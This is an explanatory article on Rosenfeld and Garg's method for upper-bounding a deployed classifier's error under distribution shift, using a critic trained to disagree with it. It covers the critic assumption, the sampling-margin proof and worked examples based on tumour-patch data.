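# Bounding a deployed classifier's error with a disagreeing critic, and the assumption behind the bound

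## What can be known about a classifier's error when there are no labels?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as tumour or no tumour for an image of tissue. Before releasing one, its developers measure how often it errs on labelled examples kept out of training. This error rate is a good guide to later performance as long as the new inputs resemble those examples. Often they do not, for example because a hospital buys another scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to a different forest. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. Correct labels for the new inputs tend to be slow and expensive to get, so whoever runs the classifier may have thousands of new inputs and no way to count the mistakes.

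It may still be possible to bound the error without labels. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) proposes training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Their disagreement gives an upper bound on the first classifier's error, provided that the correct labels are no worse for that classifier than the critic's labels are. This assumption is the difficult part, and every method for this problem needs an assumption of some kind.

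### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining stained sections of lymph node under a microscope, and the colour of the stain varies between laboratories. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying shifts that occur in practice, includes a test case based on this variation, Camelyon17-WILDS. The team took ten digitised slides from each of five Dutch hospitals and cut them into about 450,000 small square patches. The task is to tell whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour, and the answer is yes for half the patches in each part of the dataset. Three hospitals supplied the training data, and a fourth supplied the data for choosing settings. The team kept the fifth for the final test because its patches looked most unlike the rest.

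A standard image network, trained ten times from different random starting points, averaged 93.2% accuracy on fresh patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Guessing would give 50%. The fifth hospital's patches do not seem to be inherently harder, since moving one of its ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. These are baselines from 2020, and techniques that standardise or vary the stain colours can reduce the drop in accuracy. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025), for example, still uses the dataset as a test of shift.

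When Koh and colleagues chose their settings using only accuracy at the training hospitals, the runs averaged 98.7% accuracy there, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. At the fifth hospital, the same runs averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Networks that were almost equally accurate at the training hospitals therefore differed a good deal at the fifth, and without labels from the fifth, high accuracy at the training hospitals did not show which networks would do well there.

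The *source* is the distribution of patches from the three training hospitals, where labels are available. The *target* is the distribution of patches at the fifth hospital, where a real user would have images but no labels. (The benchmark includes labels for the fifth hospital, but only for checking the answers.) The *true labelling*, written y\*, is the function that gives each patch its correct label. The *deployed classifier*, written ĥ, is the trained network whose error at the fifth hospital we want to know. It stays fixed from here on.

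Its *0-1 error* on a distribution D is the probability that it gets a random input from D wrong:

ε_D(ĥ) = P[ĥ(x) ≠ y\*(x)], with x drawn from D.

Every mistake counts as 1, however close the classifier came to the correct answer, and every correct answer counts as 0. In the first set of runs above, the average source error ε_S(ĥ) was 6.8% and the average target error ε_T(ĥ) was 29.7%. Labelled source patches give a direct estimate of the source error, but the target error is unknown when the target patches have no labels.

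In a network of this type, a long series of layers turns the pixels of a patch into a list of numbers, the *features*. The last layer is linear, meaning that it computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. These scores are the *logits*, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one. A formula called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue become about 0.88 and 0.12. The largest of these numbers, here 0.88, is the classifier's *confidence*. Softmax does not ensure that the confidence equals the probability that the answer is right.

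### Changed inputs and changed labels

The dye a laboratory uses doesn't change whether tissue is tumour. If every patch would get the same label at all five hospitals, then only the distribution of inputs differs between source and target, and the rule that maps inputs to labels is the same. This is called *covariate shift*. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, work in this setting, with a single labelling function for both distributions, and so do Rosenfeld and Garg.

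The labelling can change too. Suppose that pathologists at the fifth hospital ignored very small clusters of tumour cells that pathologists elsewhere would have marked. Two identical patches could then have different labels depending on which hospital they came from. In the extreme case, the fifth hospital's images would have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, so the rise in the classifier's error would be undetectable from the unlabelled images.

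*Lecture 2*, a set of university slides (Tian, 2024), gives a classical bound in which the two changes appear as separate terms. The target error of a classifier fitted to source data is at most the sum of four things: the lowest source error that any classifier in the chosen class can reach, an allowance for finite samples, the average difference between the source and target labellings, and the total variation distance between the two input distributions. That distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no inputs in common. Under covariate shift, the labelling term is zero.

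Nobody can verify from unlabelled data that the mismatch between the source and target labellings vanishes. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, start from the general case, in which the two labellings may differ, and measure the mismatch by λ, the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. Because calculating λ requires target labels, they set it aside by assuming that both distributions share one labelling, which they regard as the usual situation in practice. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes another term from bounds of this family but keeps λ, noting that a meaningful guarantee needs some control over it and that in general it cannot be estimated without labels from the test distribution. A shared labelling seems a fair assumption for tumour patches, but it is shakier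 for offensive language, where annotators in different communities may disagree about the same sentence.

### Why every bound needs an assumption

Granting covariate shift does not get one very far, as Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed with an example small enough to check by hand. Rescaled to whole numbers, it has twelve possible inputs, 0 to 11. Source inputs are always odd and target inputs are always even. Every labelled source example has the label 0, and the natural classifier to deploy is one that always answers 0. Two true labellings fit everything anyone has observed:

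| | Odd inputs (source) | Even inputs (target) | Source error of "always 0" | Target error of "always 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Labelling B | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

Covariate shift holds in both rows, since each labelling is one fixed function for both source and target. The labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample are also the same in both rows. Any procedure given these samples must therefore return the same number (or the same distribution of numbers, if it uses randomness) whether A or B is the true labelling. A bound below 100% would be false under B, so only a bound of 100% holds under both.

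This can happen even when the target lies close to the source. Here, the even numbers sit between the odd ones, any interval contains nearly the same share of each, and the difference shrinks as the points get denser. The problem also remains when the source and target share inputs. Ben-David and colleagues point out that every missing point could have a very small probability under the source without changing the result. The labels of the even numbers would then be discoverable in principle, but a sample of ordinary size would hardly ever contain an even number. The same problem is common with images. A patch from the fifth hospital is unlikely to match any training patch pixel for pixel, so almost any assignment of labels to the new patches is compatible with covariate shift.

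The 2010 paper generalises the example into a theorem about learning. For any learning method and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the method a target error of at least 50% with probability at least one half, even when covariate shift holds and the input distributions are as close as one likes in the interval sense. The proof uses the table, which shows that any classifier's target errors under A and under B add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A companion theorem replaces the closeness of the inputs with the assumption that some classifier in the class has low error on both distributions, and shows that this is not enough either. Earlier results show that the two assumptions together are enough, but the second is a condition on λ and so depends on labels that nobody has.

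A common remedy is to re-weight the source examples so that those more like the target count for more. Ben-David and colleagues construct two problems with identical labelled source data and identical unlabelled target data. Re-weighting cuts the target error from 100% to nearly zero in one problem and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. Collecting more data helps only slowly. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

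Most people would bet on labelling A over labelling B, because a world in which every odd number is 0 and every even number is 1 looks contrived. That bet relies on a belief about what true labellings tend to be like, and the belief does not come from the samples. Rosenfeld and Garg accept the impossibility and conclude that, since some assumption is unavoidable, it should be one that a user can understand well enough to guess when it will fail. They add that a method supported only by a good record on past shifts also relies on an assumption, which is that whatever made it work before will be true again.

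### Estimates and upper bounds

An estimate of the target error should be close to the true error on average, but it may be too high or too low. An upper bound should not be below the true error. Because samples are finite, the bound is usually allowed to fail with a small probability δ, which Rosenfeld and Garg mostly set to 1%.

They compare their bound with four estimators, all of which work from softmax outputs:

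- Average confidence takes the mean confidence on target inputs as the accuracy. If that mean is 0.85, the estimated error is 15%.
- Difference of confidences starts from the measured source error and adds the fall in mean confidence between source and target. With a source error of 7% and a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, the estimate is 17%.
- Average thresholded confidence looks for a threshold on the source such that the share of inputs above it equals the share the classifier gets right. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is the estimated error. (One variant replaces confidence by negative entropy, a measure of how far the softmax output concentrates on few classes.)
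- Confidence optimal transport pairs the softmax outputs on the target with labels from the source, each label written as a 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. The estimated error is half the average distance. Since the labels come from the source, the pairing presumes that the classes are about equally common in both places.

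Average confidence would equal the classifier's accuracy on the target if the classifier were calibrated there, meaning that it was correct on 80% of the inputs to which it gives confidence 0.8, and likewise at every other level. Developers can calibrate a network's confidence on labelled source data, as Rosenfeld and Garg do for all four estimators, but this calibration may not hold after a shift, and checking it requires target labels. In the example with odd and even numbers, each of the four estimators would give the same figure under A and under B. On real shifts, they often overstate accuracy.

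Researchers judge a bound by applying it to many shifts for which they have target labels. *Coverage* is the share of those shifts on which the true error does not exceed the bound, and each exception is a *violation*. Suppose the true errors at four new hospitals are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. An estimator that gives 14%, 16%, 34% and 36% is off by 4 points each time, but its coverage as a bound is 50%. A method that gives 25%, 35%, 45% and 55% is off by 15 points each time and covers all four. Which is preferable depends on the consequences of a mistake, and a hospital deciding whether to rely on a tumour classifier has good reason to care about violations.

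High coverage alone does not make a method useful, because a method that always gives a bound of 100% has perfect coverage. A bound at or near 100% is *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. The classical bound in Tian's slides becomes vacuous when source and target have no inputs in common, since the total variation distance alone is then 1. Even a bound of 55% does not show that the classifier beats guessing when there are two equally common classes, as in the tumour data, because a coin toss then has an error of 50%.

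## How does a disagreeing critic give an upper bound on error?

Rosenfeld and Garg's method relies on the fact that counting how often two classifiers disagree takes only inputs, while counting a classifier's mistakes also takes correct labels. Let ε_D(h, h′) be the probability that the classifiers h and h′ give different answers on a random input from the distribution D. A classifier ĥ errs exactly where it disagrees with the true labelling y\*, so its 0-1 error is a special case: ε_D(ĥ) = ε_D(ĥ, y\*).

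The *disagreement discrepancy* of two classifiers is their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′).

The discrepancy between two classifiers lies between −1 and 1 and is the same whichever classifier comes first. A pair that disagrees on 21% of target inputs and 3% of source inputs has a discrepancy of 18 percentage points. A pair that disagrees on 60% of target inputs and 50% of source inputs has a discrepancy of only 10 points, although it disagrees more often on both.

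### From an identity to an assumption

Let ĥ be one of the two classifiers and the true labelling y\* the other. Then Δ(ĥ, y\*) is the target error minus the source error, and moving the source error to the other side gives

ε_T(ĥ) = ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, y\*).

This identity holds for every classifier and every shift, as long as the same labelling applies to both source and target. The tumour classifier has an error of 6.8% at the training hospitals and 29.7% at the fifth hospital, so the discrepancy is 22.9 points. Calculating it required labels from the fifth hospital, so the identity is not useful by itself, but it reduces the problem to one unknown number, the discrepancy between ĥ and the true labelling.

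A critic h′ gives a guess at how much the shift from source to target could raise ĥ's error. Suppose h′ disagrees with ĥ on 3% of the source data and 21% of the target data. If the critic's answers were the correct labels, these would be ĥ's error rates, and the shift would raise its error by 18 points. If the shift raises ĥ's error by no more than 18 points under the true labels, the target error is at most the true source error plus 18 points.

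Rosenfeld and Garg expect this because developers train the critic specifically to disagree with ĥ on the target, whereas nobody chose the true labelling to make ĥ fail. The true labelling does influence ĥ through training, and the resulting discrepancy may be large. But if the set of possible critics is rich enough, it should contain one whose discrepancy with ĥ is at least as large.

This expectation is the *critic assumption*, and it comes in two forms. Let H be the critic class, here the linear functions of the network's features or logits, and let h\* be the member of H with the largest discrepancy from ĥ. The ideal form is Δ(ĥ, y\*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h\*). It is automatically true if H contains the true labelling. However, finding h\* is computationally intractable, so the theorem uses the trained form, in which h′ is the critic that training actually finds:

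Δ(ĥ, y\*) ≤ Δ(ĥ, h′).

The trained form is a stronger assumption, because h′ may have a smaller discrepancy than h\*. Rosenfeld and Garg describe the gap roughly. If the ideal form holds, then with high probability the truth's discrepancy exceeds that of h′ by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the samples grow, and the other depends on how closely the smooth loss used in training follows the actual count of disagreements. A badly trained critic has a smaller discrepancy, so it gives a smaller upper bound on error and makes the classifier look more accurate. Marchant and colleagues warn that such a bound is deceptively tight and may be false.

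The class H has to be limited, because an unrestricted critic could agree with ĥ on the source and disagree with it almost everywhere on the target, which would push the bound towards 100%. The assumption has to hold only for the particular ĥ whose error we want to bound, not for every possible classifier.

By the identity, the trained form of the assumption is equivalent to the inequality ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + Δ(ĥ, h′), as Rosenfeld and Garg note, so anyone who doubts the inequality should doubt the assumption equally. The restatement helps because a claim about labelling functions is easier to think about than a claim about an unknown error rate. The claim is also fairly modest, since it compares only two totals. The bound can hold even if the critic disputes entirely the wrong patches, so its disagreements do not show which of the classifier's answers are mistaken.

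### The theorem and its proof

The inequality refers to whole distributions, and a user has only samples. Suppose there are n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs, and let ε̂ and Δ̂ stand for values measured on them. Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem states that, if the trained form of the critic assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε̂_S(ĥ) + Δ̂(ĥ, h′) + √[ (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ].

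The last term is the *sampling margin*. To derive it, write out the right-hand side of the earlier inequality in full:

ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ, y\*) − ε_S(ĥ, h′) + ε_T(ĥ, h′).

The samples give an estimate of each of the three probabilities on the right. The first two use the same source examples, so the proof treats them together. Each source example adds 1/n_S if ĥ gets it wrong and subtracts 1/n_S if ĥ and the critic disagree on it, which leaves four cases:

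| Source example | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|
| ĥ is right and the critic agrees with it | 0 |
| ĥ is right and the critic disagrees with it | −1/n_S |
| ĥ is wrong and the critic agrees with it | +1/n_S |
| ĥ is wrong and the critic disagrees with it | 0 |

With more than two classes, the last row includes examples where ĥ and the critic give different wrong answers. Rosenfeld and Garg left this case out of the list in their preprint and covered it in the published version. Each target input contributes 1/n_T if ĥ and the critic disagree on it and 0 otherwise.

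The contributions add up to the measured source error plus the measured discrepancy. The expected value of this sum is the right-hand side of the inequality, which by assumption is at least the target error. The bound can therefore fail only if the measured sum falls well below its expected value by chance.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits that risk. It applies to independent random quantities that each stay within an interval of known width. The probability that their sum falls short of its expectation by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/W), where W is the sum of the squared widths. A source contribution lies between −1/n_S and +1/n_S, a width of 2/n_S. A target contribution lies between 0 and 1/n_T, a width of 1/n_T. Hence

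W = n_S (2/n_S)² + n_T (1/n_T)² = 4/n_S + 1/n_T.

Setting exp(−2t²/W) equal to δ and solving for t gives t = √[(4/n_S + 1/n_T) ln(1/δ) / 2]. Putting the two fractions over a common denominator gives the margin in the theorem.

The factor 4 comes from using each source example twice, once to compare ĥ with the correct label and once to compare it with the critic. The two comparisons enter with opposite signs, so a single example can move the sum up or down. That doubles the width of the interval containing the example's possible contributions, and squaring the width turns 2 into 4. The factor applies to the source term, and it appears next to n_T in the final formula only because the source and target terms are written over a common denominator.

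The number of source examples often limits how small the margin can be. With 10,000 of them and δ = 0.01, the margin stays above 3.0 points however many target inputs there are. For a fixed total number of samples, the margin is smallest with twice as many source examples as target inputs. This is a little inconvenient because only the source examples need labels.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples. The fifth hospital's tumour patches all come from ten slides. If the target is patches from these ten slides, a random selection of them is a proper sample. But if the target is all the tissue the hospital will examine next year, thousands of patches from ten slides carry much less information than thousands of independent ones, so the formula gives too small a margin.

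### The procedure

In practice, the method has four steps.

1. Split the data. Hold out some labelled source examples that are new to both ĥ and the critics, and some target inputs that are new to the critics. Use other source and target inputs to train the critics.
2. Train many critics, from different starting points and with different settings. Each one learns to repeat ĥ's answer on source inputs and to give some other answer on target inputs. This step uses ĥ's own answers and no true labels.
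3. Measure every critic's discrepancy on the held-out data, and keep the critic with the largest.
4. Measure ĥ's error on the held-out source examples, then add the critic's held-out discrepancy and the sampling margin.

Mishra and Liu chose each critic from a set of 30 trained on the same data. Marchant and colleagues froze the deployed network's weights and built their critic by adding one trainable linear layer that transformed the network's logits.

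The discrepancy is much smaller when measured on new data. When Rosenfeld and Garg compared their own loss with other ways of training critics, the critics trained with it had an average discrepancy of 83 points on the training data and 33 points on the test data. Most of what these critics had learned was specific to their training inputs. Using the training figure in step 4 would have pushed many of the bounds close to 100%.

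The critic class includes ĥ itself, because ĥ's answers are a linear function of its features (and, trivially, of its logits). Its discrepancy with itself is zero, so the best critic in the class never has a negative discrepancy, and the ideal bound is never below the source error. If the new hospital's patches are easier than the old ones, the method cannot show it.

### Why it is safe to keep the largest value

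Step 3 uses the held-out data to pick a critic, and step 4 uses the same data to measure it. Statisticians usually distrust this because the winner of a comparison was probably lucky, so its measured score is probably too high. The proof above also assumes that the critic was fixed before anyone looked at the held-out samples, but step 3 uses those samples to select it.

Training 30 or 300 critics requires no correction to δ, because luck in selecting among them can only raise the bound. Once training is over, the 30 candidates are fixed, and one of them, h_b, has the largest true discrepancy. Nobody knows which one it is, but its identity does not depend on the held-out samples. If any candidate satisfies the critic assumption, then h_b does too, because its true discrepancy is at least as large. The theorem therefore applies to h_b, and the bound computed from it holds with probability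 at least 1 − δ. Step 3 keeps the critic with the largest held-out discrepancy, so the reported bound is at least as high as the bound from h_b and is true whenever that bound is true.

Taking the largest measured discrepancy among the critics loosens the bound. Suppose all 30 critics had a true discrepancy of 18 points and their measured values scattered independently around it with a standard deviation of half a point. The largest would then average about 19 points. Real critics share the same held-out inputs, so their measurement errors tend to be correlated and the overestimate should be smaller.

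Another option is to split the held-out data again, using one part to choose the critic and the other to measure it. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest this for choosing between critics trained with two different losses, when there is enough data. Splitting removes the upward bias, but with 10,000 held-out samples on each side, halving them raises the margin from 3.4 to 4.8 points. It also needs the slightly stronger assumption that the chosen critic itself is damaging enough, which may not hold if the first half of the data led to the wrong choice.

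This guarantee does not cover reporting the lowest of several bounds, because the lowest is more likely to be too low by chance. Every critic would have to satisfy the assumption, and the bounds would still need a correction. The simplest correction for 30 bounds is to replace δ, the allowed probability of failure, with δ/30, which would raise a margin of 3.4 points to 4.5.

### A worked example

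Suppose the held-out data consist of 10,000 source examples and 10,000 target inputs, and that δ = 0.01. The classifier's source error is 8%. The selected critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 21% of target inputs, which gives a discrepancy of 18 points. The margin is

√[ (10,000 + 40,000) × 4.605 / (2 × 10,000 × 10,000) ] ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 points. The bound is therefore 8 + 18 + 3.4 = 29.4%, which means that the classifier should be right on at least 70.6% of target inputs.

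Suppose somebody later labels the target and finds the true error. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the measured source error and disagreements equal their true values. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| True target error | Discrepancy of the true labelling | Critic assumption (at most 18 points) | Bound (29.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 points | holds | true |
| 28% | 20 points | fails | true |
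| 30% | 22 points | fails | false |

If the true error is 20%, the bound of 29.4% holds, although it is 9.4 points too high. If the true error is 30%, the true labels imply 4 points more error than the critic does. The margin covers only 3.4 of those points, so the true error exceeds the bound by 0.6 points.

At 28%, the assumption is false by 2 points, but the 3.4-point margin is large enough to make up the difference. The theorem no longer guarantees the bound, but the bound would usually be true if the user repeated the whole exercise with fresh samples. It would fail only if chance lowered the sum of the measured terms by more than 1.4 points. That would happen less than once in a hundred attempts, because the sum's standard deviation is only about half a point. The margin is so large because Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for the widest swing each sample could cause, and most source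 examples here contribute nothing. A calculation based on the actual spread would give a margin of about 1.2 points.

In this example, any true error between 26% and 29.4% would satisfy the bound even though the assumption had failed. High coverage in tests on past shifts is therefore good evidence that the whole procedure works at those sample sizes, but weaker evidence that the assumption holds. With a million samples on each side, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points and the bound to 26.3%, so the case with a true error of 28% would violate the bound. More data tighten the bound by shrinking the margin, which leaves less room to absorb the critic's shortfall.

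The slack can be very large when samples are small. In the BREEDS benchmarks, the source and target contain different kinds of object from the same broad classes, and Rosenfeld and Garg report that some of these shifts have as few as 68 test samples. Take 68 target inputs together with 5,000 source examples. The margin is

√[ (5,000 + 272) × 4.605 / (2 × 5,000 × 68) ] ≈ 0.189,

or almost 19 points. Unlimited source examples would reduce it only to 18.4 points, so here the target sample is the bottleneck. With the error and disagreements of the example above, the bound would be about 45%. A classifier that made no mistakes at all, paired with a critic that found nothing to dispute, would still get a bound of 19%. A true bound at this sample size therefore shows very little about whether the critic was damaging enough.

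A bound can be false because the sample was unlucky or because the assumption fails. If the assumption holds, the probability of a false bound is at most δ, and a new sample from the same target would probably give a true one. If the assumption fails by a clear amount, a large sample will give a false bound nearly every time. The 99% in the theorem accounts only for unlucky samples and is not the probability that the assumption is true for a given hospital. Lowering δ does little to address doubts about the assumption, since going from 1% to 0.1% in the first example would add only 0.8 points to the bound.

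### If the labelling changes

So far, one labelling has applied to both source and target. Mishra and Liu give a version of the theorem without this condition. Let y_S\* and y_T\* be the true labellings on source and target, and let g be the classifier in the class that attains λ, the smallest possible sum of source error and target error. For any classifier h,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, g) + λ.

The proof needs only the fact that if h differs from y_T\* on some input, then h differs from g or g differs from y_T\* on that input. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_T(h, g) plus the target error of g. By the definition of the discrepancy, ε_T(h, g) equals ε_S(h, g) + Δ(h, g). The same argument on the source shows that ε_S(h, g) is at most the source error of h plus the source error of g. Together, these steps bound the target error of h by its source error plus Δ(h, g) plus λ, where λ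 is the sum of g's source and target errors. One then replaces g with a trained critic and adds the sampling margin as before, with λ remaining as a fourth term in the bound.

Without λ, the bound can fail. Suppose the fifth hospital's patches had exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but its pathologists labelled 5% of them differently, and ĥ agreed with the old labels on all of those. A source error of 8% would become a target error of 13%. No critic could detect this change, because any two classifiers disagree equally often on source and target when the input distributions are identical, so every discrepancy is zero apart from sampling noise. With 10,000 samples on each side, the bound without λ would be about 11.4%, which is below the true error. Any single classifier must be wrong under one of the two labellings on each disputed patch, so λ is at least 5 points, and including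 it raises the bound to at least 16.4%.

Because nobody can calculate λ without target labels, Mishra and Liu say that their general bound gives only a qualitative relationship to the target error. Someone with a few hundred labelled target examples could use them to measure the classifier's error directly. With 500 labels and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives that measurement a margin of 6.8 points, without a critic or any assumption about one.

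In the general version, Mishra and Liu pick g from the class itself, so the ideal form of the critic assumption holds for g automatically, but everything the class cannot represent goes into λ. A shared labelling is then not enough to make λ zero, because some classifier in the class must also match that labelling on both source and target. If the true labelling is shared but is not a linear function of the features, one can either keep a positive λ that nobody can calculate or return to Rosenfeld and Garg's version and assume that some linear critic's disagreement with the deployed classifier rises from source to target at least as much as the true labelling's does.

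## Why is the critic class restricted, and what does that assume?

If the critic can be any function, it maximises its disagreement discrepancy with ĥ by disagreeing wherever the target density exceeds the source density and agreeing everywhere else. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the source and target densities at an input x, meaning how common such inputs are in each distribution. Disagreeing with ĥ at x adds p_T(x) to the disagreement on the target and p_S(x) to the disagreement on the source, so it changes the discrepancy by p_T(x) − p_S(x), which is positive only where the target density is higher. Marchant and colleagues derive the same rule for what a perfect critic would answer at each input.

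In a small example, inputs fall into three regions, and the ratio of target density to source density is constant within each region.

| Region | Share of source | Share of target | Change in discrepancy if the critic disagrees there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

The best critic disagrees with the classifier throughout region 3. It disagrees on 50% of target inputs and 10% of source inputs, so its discrepancy is 40 points. Also disagreeing in region 2 would add 30 points to both rates and leave the discrepancy unchanged, while also disagreeing in region 1 would reduce it to zero.

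The total variation distance, which appears in the classical bound in Tian's slides, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. An unrestricted critic can disagree with ĥ on any set it likes, so its largest discrepancy is exactly this distance, here 0.4. The true labelling can't exceed it either, because ĥ's mistakes also form some set of inputs. Hence, writing TV(S, T) for the distance,

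ε_T(ĥ) ≤ ε_S(ĥ) + TV(S, T).

This bound assumes that the source and target share a labelling, but it assumes nothing about the critic. It can't be lowered without an assumption about the critic, because a classifier that is wrong everywhere in region 3 and nowhere else has a source error of 10% and a target error of 50%.

Distributions of images often barely overlap. If the colour of the stain always revealed whether a patch came from the fifth hospital, a critic could agree with ĥ on the old colours and disagree with it on the new one. Its discrepancy would be 100 points however accurate ĥ was on the new patches, so the bound would be vacuous for every classifier. The same happens with the odd and even numbers, where the total variation distance is 1.

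### What a smaller class gains and loses

Divide region 3 into halves, 3a and 3b, and suppose ĥ predicts 0 everywhere. Let the critic class contain only three classifiers: ĥ itself, one that predicts 1 on 3a and 0 elsewhere, and one that predicts 1 on 3b and 0 elsewhere. Each of the two new classifiers disagrees with ĥ on 25% of the target and 5% of the source, so the largest discrepancy in the class is 20 points instead of 40. The table compares the two bounds for several true labellings, ignoring the sampling margin.

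| Where ĥ is wrong | Source error | Target error | Bound, any critic | Bound, restricted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Region 2 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Region 3a | 5% | 25% | 45% | 25% |
| All of region 3 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% (false) |

The restricted class lowers the bound by 20 points in every row. In the last row, the true labelling has a discrepancy of 40 points and no critic in the class has more than 20, so the critic assumption fails and the bound is false. Restricting the class assumes that at least one remaining critic has a discrepancy as large as the true labelling's. The unrestricted bound does not need this assumption, but for most image shifts it would be close to 100%.

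### Older bounds that cover a whole class

Researchers restricted the class long before anyone trained critics in this way. *H-divergence* measures how well classifiers in a class H can tell source inputs from target inputs. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) built an error bound on this idea. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, refined it into *HΔH-divergence*, which looks at pairs of classifiers. (The Δ in this name stands for the set of inputs on which two classifiers differ, and not for the disagreement discrepancy.) Apart from a conventional factor of 2, it is

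D_H = the maximum, over all h and h′ in H, of |ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′)|.

The resulting bound follows from the general version of the theorem, in which g is the classifier in H with the smallest combined error λ on source and target. Both h and g belong to H, so the term Δ(h, g) in that version is at most D_H, and

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D_H + λ.

The distance originally counted disagreements. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour et al., 2009) extended it to arbitrary loss functions and showed how to estimate it from finite samples.

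These bounds hold for every classifier in H at once, which makes them looser than a bound on ĥ alone could be. D_H is the largest discrepancy over all pairs of classifiers in H, and the pair that attains it need not include ĥ. The three-member class above has a D_H of 0.4, because the classifier that answers 1 on 3a and the one that answers 1 on 3b differ from each other on all of region 3. The largest discrepancy with ĥ is only 0.2. A hospital that wants to know about one classifier doesn't need a guarantee about the others, and Rosenfeld and Garg add that maximising over all pairs is intractable. The older bounds also require an assumption about the labels, since they are useful only if λ is small.

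Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with a drawing in which a linear classifier learns to separate circles from squares on the source. The target points appear as triangles because nobody knows their labels. Four points on a plane are enough to reproduce the argument. Let the source consist of a square at (−1, 0) and a circle at (1, 0), and the target of points at (−1, 5) and (1, 5). Each distribution puts half its weight on each of its two points. The table gives three linear classifiers and one labelling that no linear classifier can produce.

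| Point | Upright classifier | Right-tilted classifier | Left-tilted classifier | Opposite-corners labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (−1, 0) | square | square | square | square |
| Source (1, 0) | circle | circle | circle | circle |
| Target (−1, 5) | square | square | circle | circle |
| Target (1, 5) | circle | square | circle | square |

All four columns fit the source labels. A horizontal line halfway up separates the source points from the target points, so the H-divergence takes its largest value, 1. The HΔH-divergence is also 1, because a classifier that answers "circle" above that line and "square" below it disagrees with an always-"square" classifier on every target point and no source point. Both older bounds are therefore vacuous for any deployed classifier.

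Suppose the deployed classifier is the upright one, which leaves the widest margin between the source points. To reach a discrepancy of 1, a critic would have to keep both source labels and swap both target labels, as in the last column. No straight boundary can do this, because the two squares would sit at opposite corners of a rectangle and the two circles at the other corners. The centre of the rectangle would then have to lie on both sides of the line. The largest discrepancy a linear critic can reach is 0.5, which either tilted classifier achieves, so the critic bound is 50%.

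If the deployed classifier is the left-tilted one, the right-tilted one is a critic with a discrepancy of 1, and the bound is 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg consider a vacuous bound correct in such a case, because a labelling as simple as the classifier would make every target answer wrong. For the upright classifier, only the opposite-corners labelling would do that, and they think such labellings are unlikely in practice.

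### The ideal form and the trained form

The ideal form of the critic assumption, which refers to the best critic in the class, holds automatically if the class contains the true labelling. It can also hold if the class does not contain the true labelling, as in the region 2 row of the three-region example.

The trained form refers to the critic that training returns, so it can fail even when the classifier that gives the true labels is in the class. Suppose the upright classifier is deployed and the left-tilted classifier gives the true labels. The left-tilted classifier is linear, so the ideal form holds, with 50 points on each side. If training got stuck and returned a copy of the deployed classifier, the measured discrepancy would be zero. The bound would then be 0% plus the sampling margin, while the true error would be 50%.

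Marchant and colleagues say the trained form depends on how expressive the critic class is, how good the surrogate loss is, and how well the optimisation works. Of these, only expressiveness matters to the ideal form. Adding functions to the class can never make a true ideal form false, because the maximum cannot fall. This isn't guaranteed for the trained form, since a larger class may be harder to search and makes it easier for training to fit peculiarities of the sample.

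Rosenfeld and Garg state both forms for one classifier at a time. This matters because the assumption can hold for one classifier and fail for another, even when the data, labels and critic class are the same. In the four-point example, if the opposite-corners labelling is the truth and the critics are still linear, the assumption fails for the upright classifier, which gets both target points wrong and so has an error of 100%, above its bound of 50%. It holds for the left-tilted classifier, which gets one target point wrong and so has an error of 50%, below its bound of 100%.

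The classifiers that matter in practice are the ones people want to use, such as networks trained in the ordinary way to reduce error on source data. A condition on one classifier has the disadvantage that a good record doesn't automatically carry over when a hospital retrains its network. Retraining also changes the features, so the critic class is no longer the same set of functions of the image.

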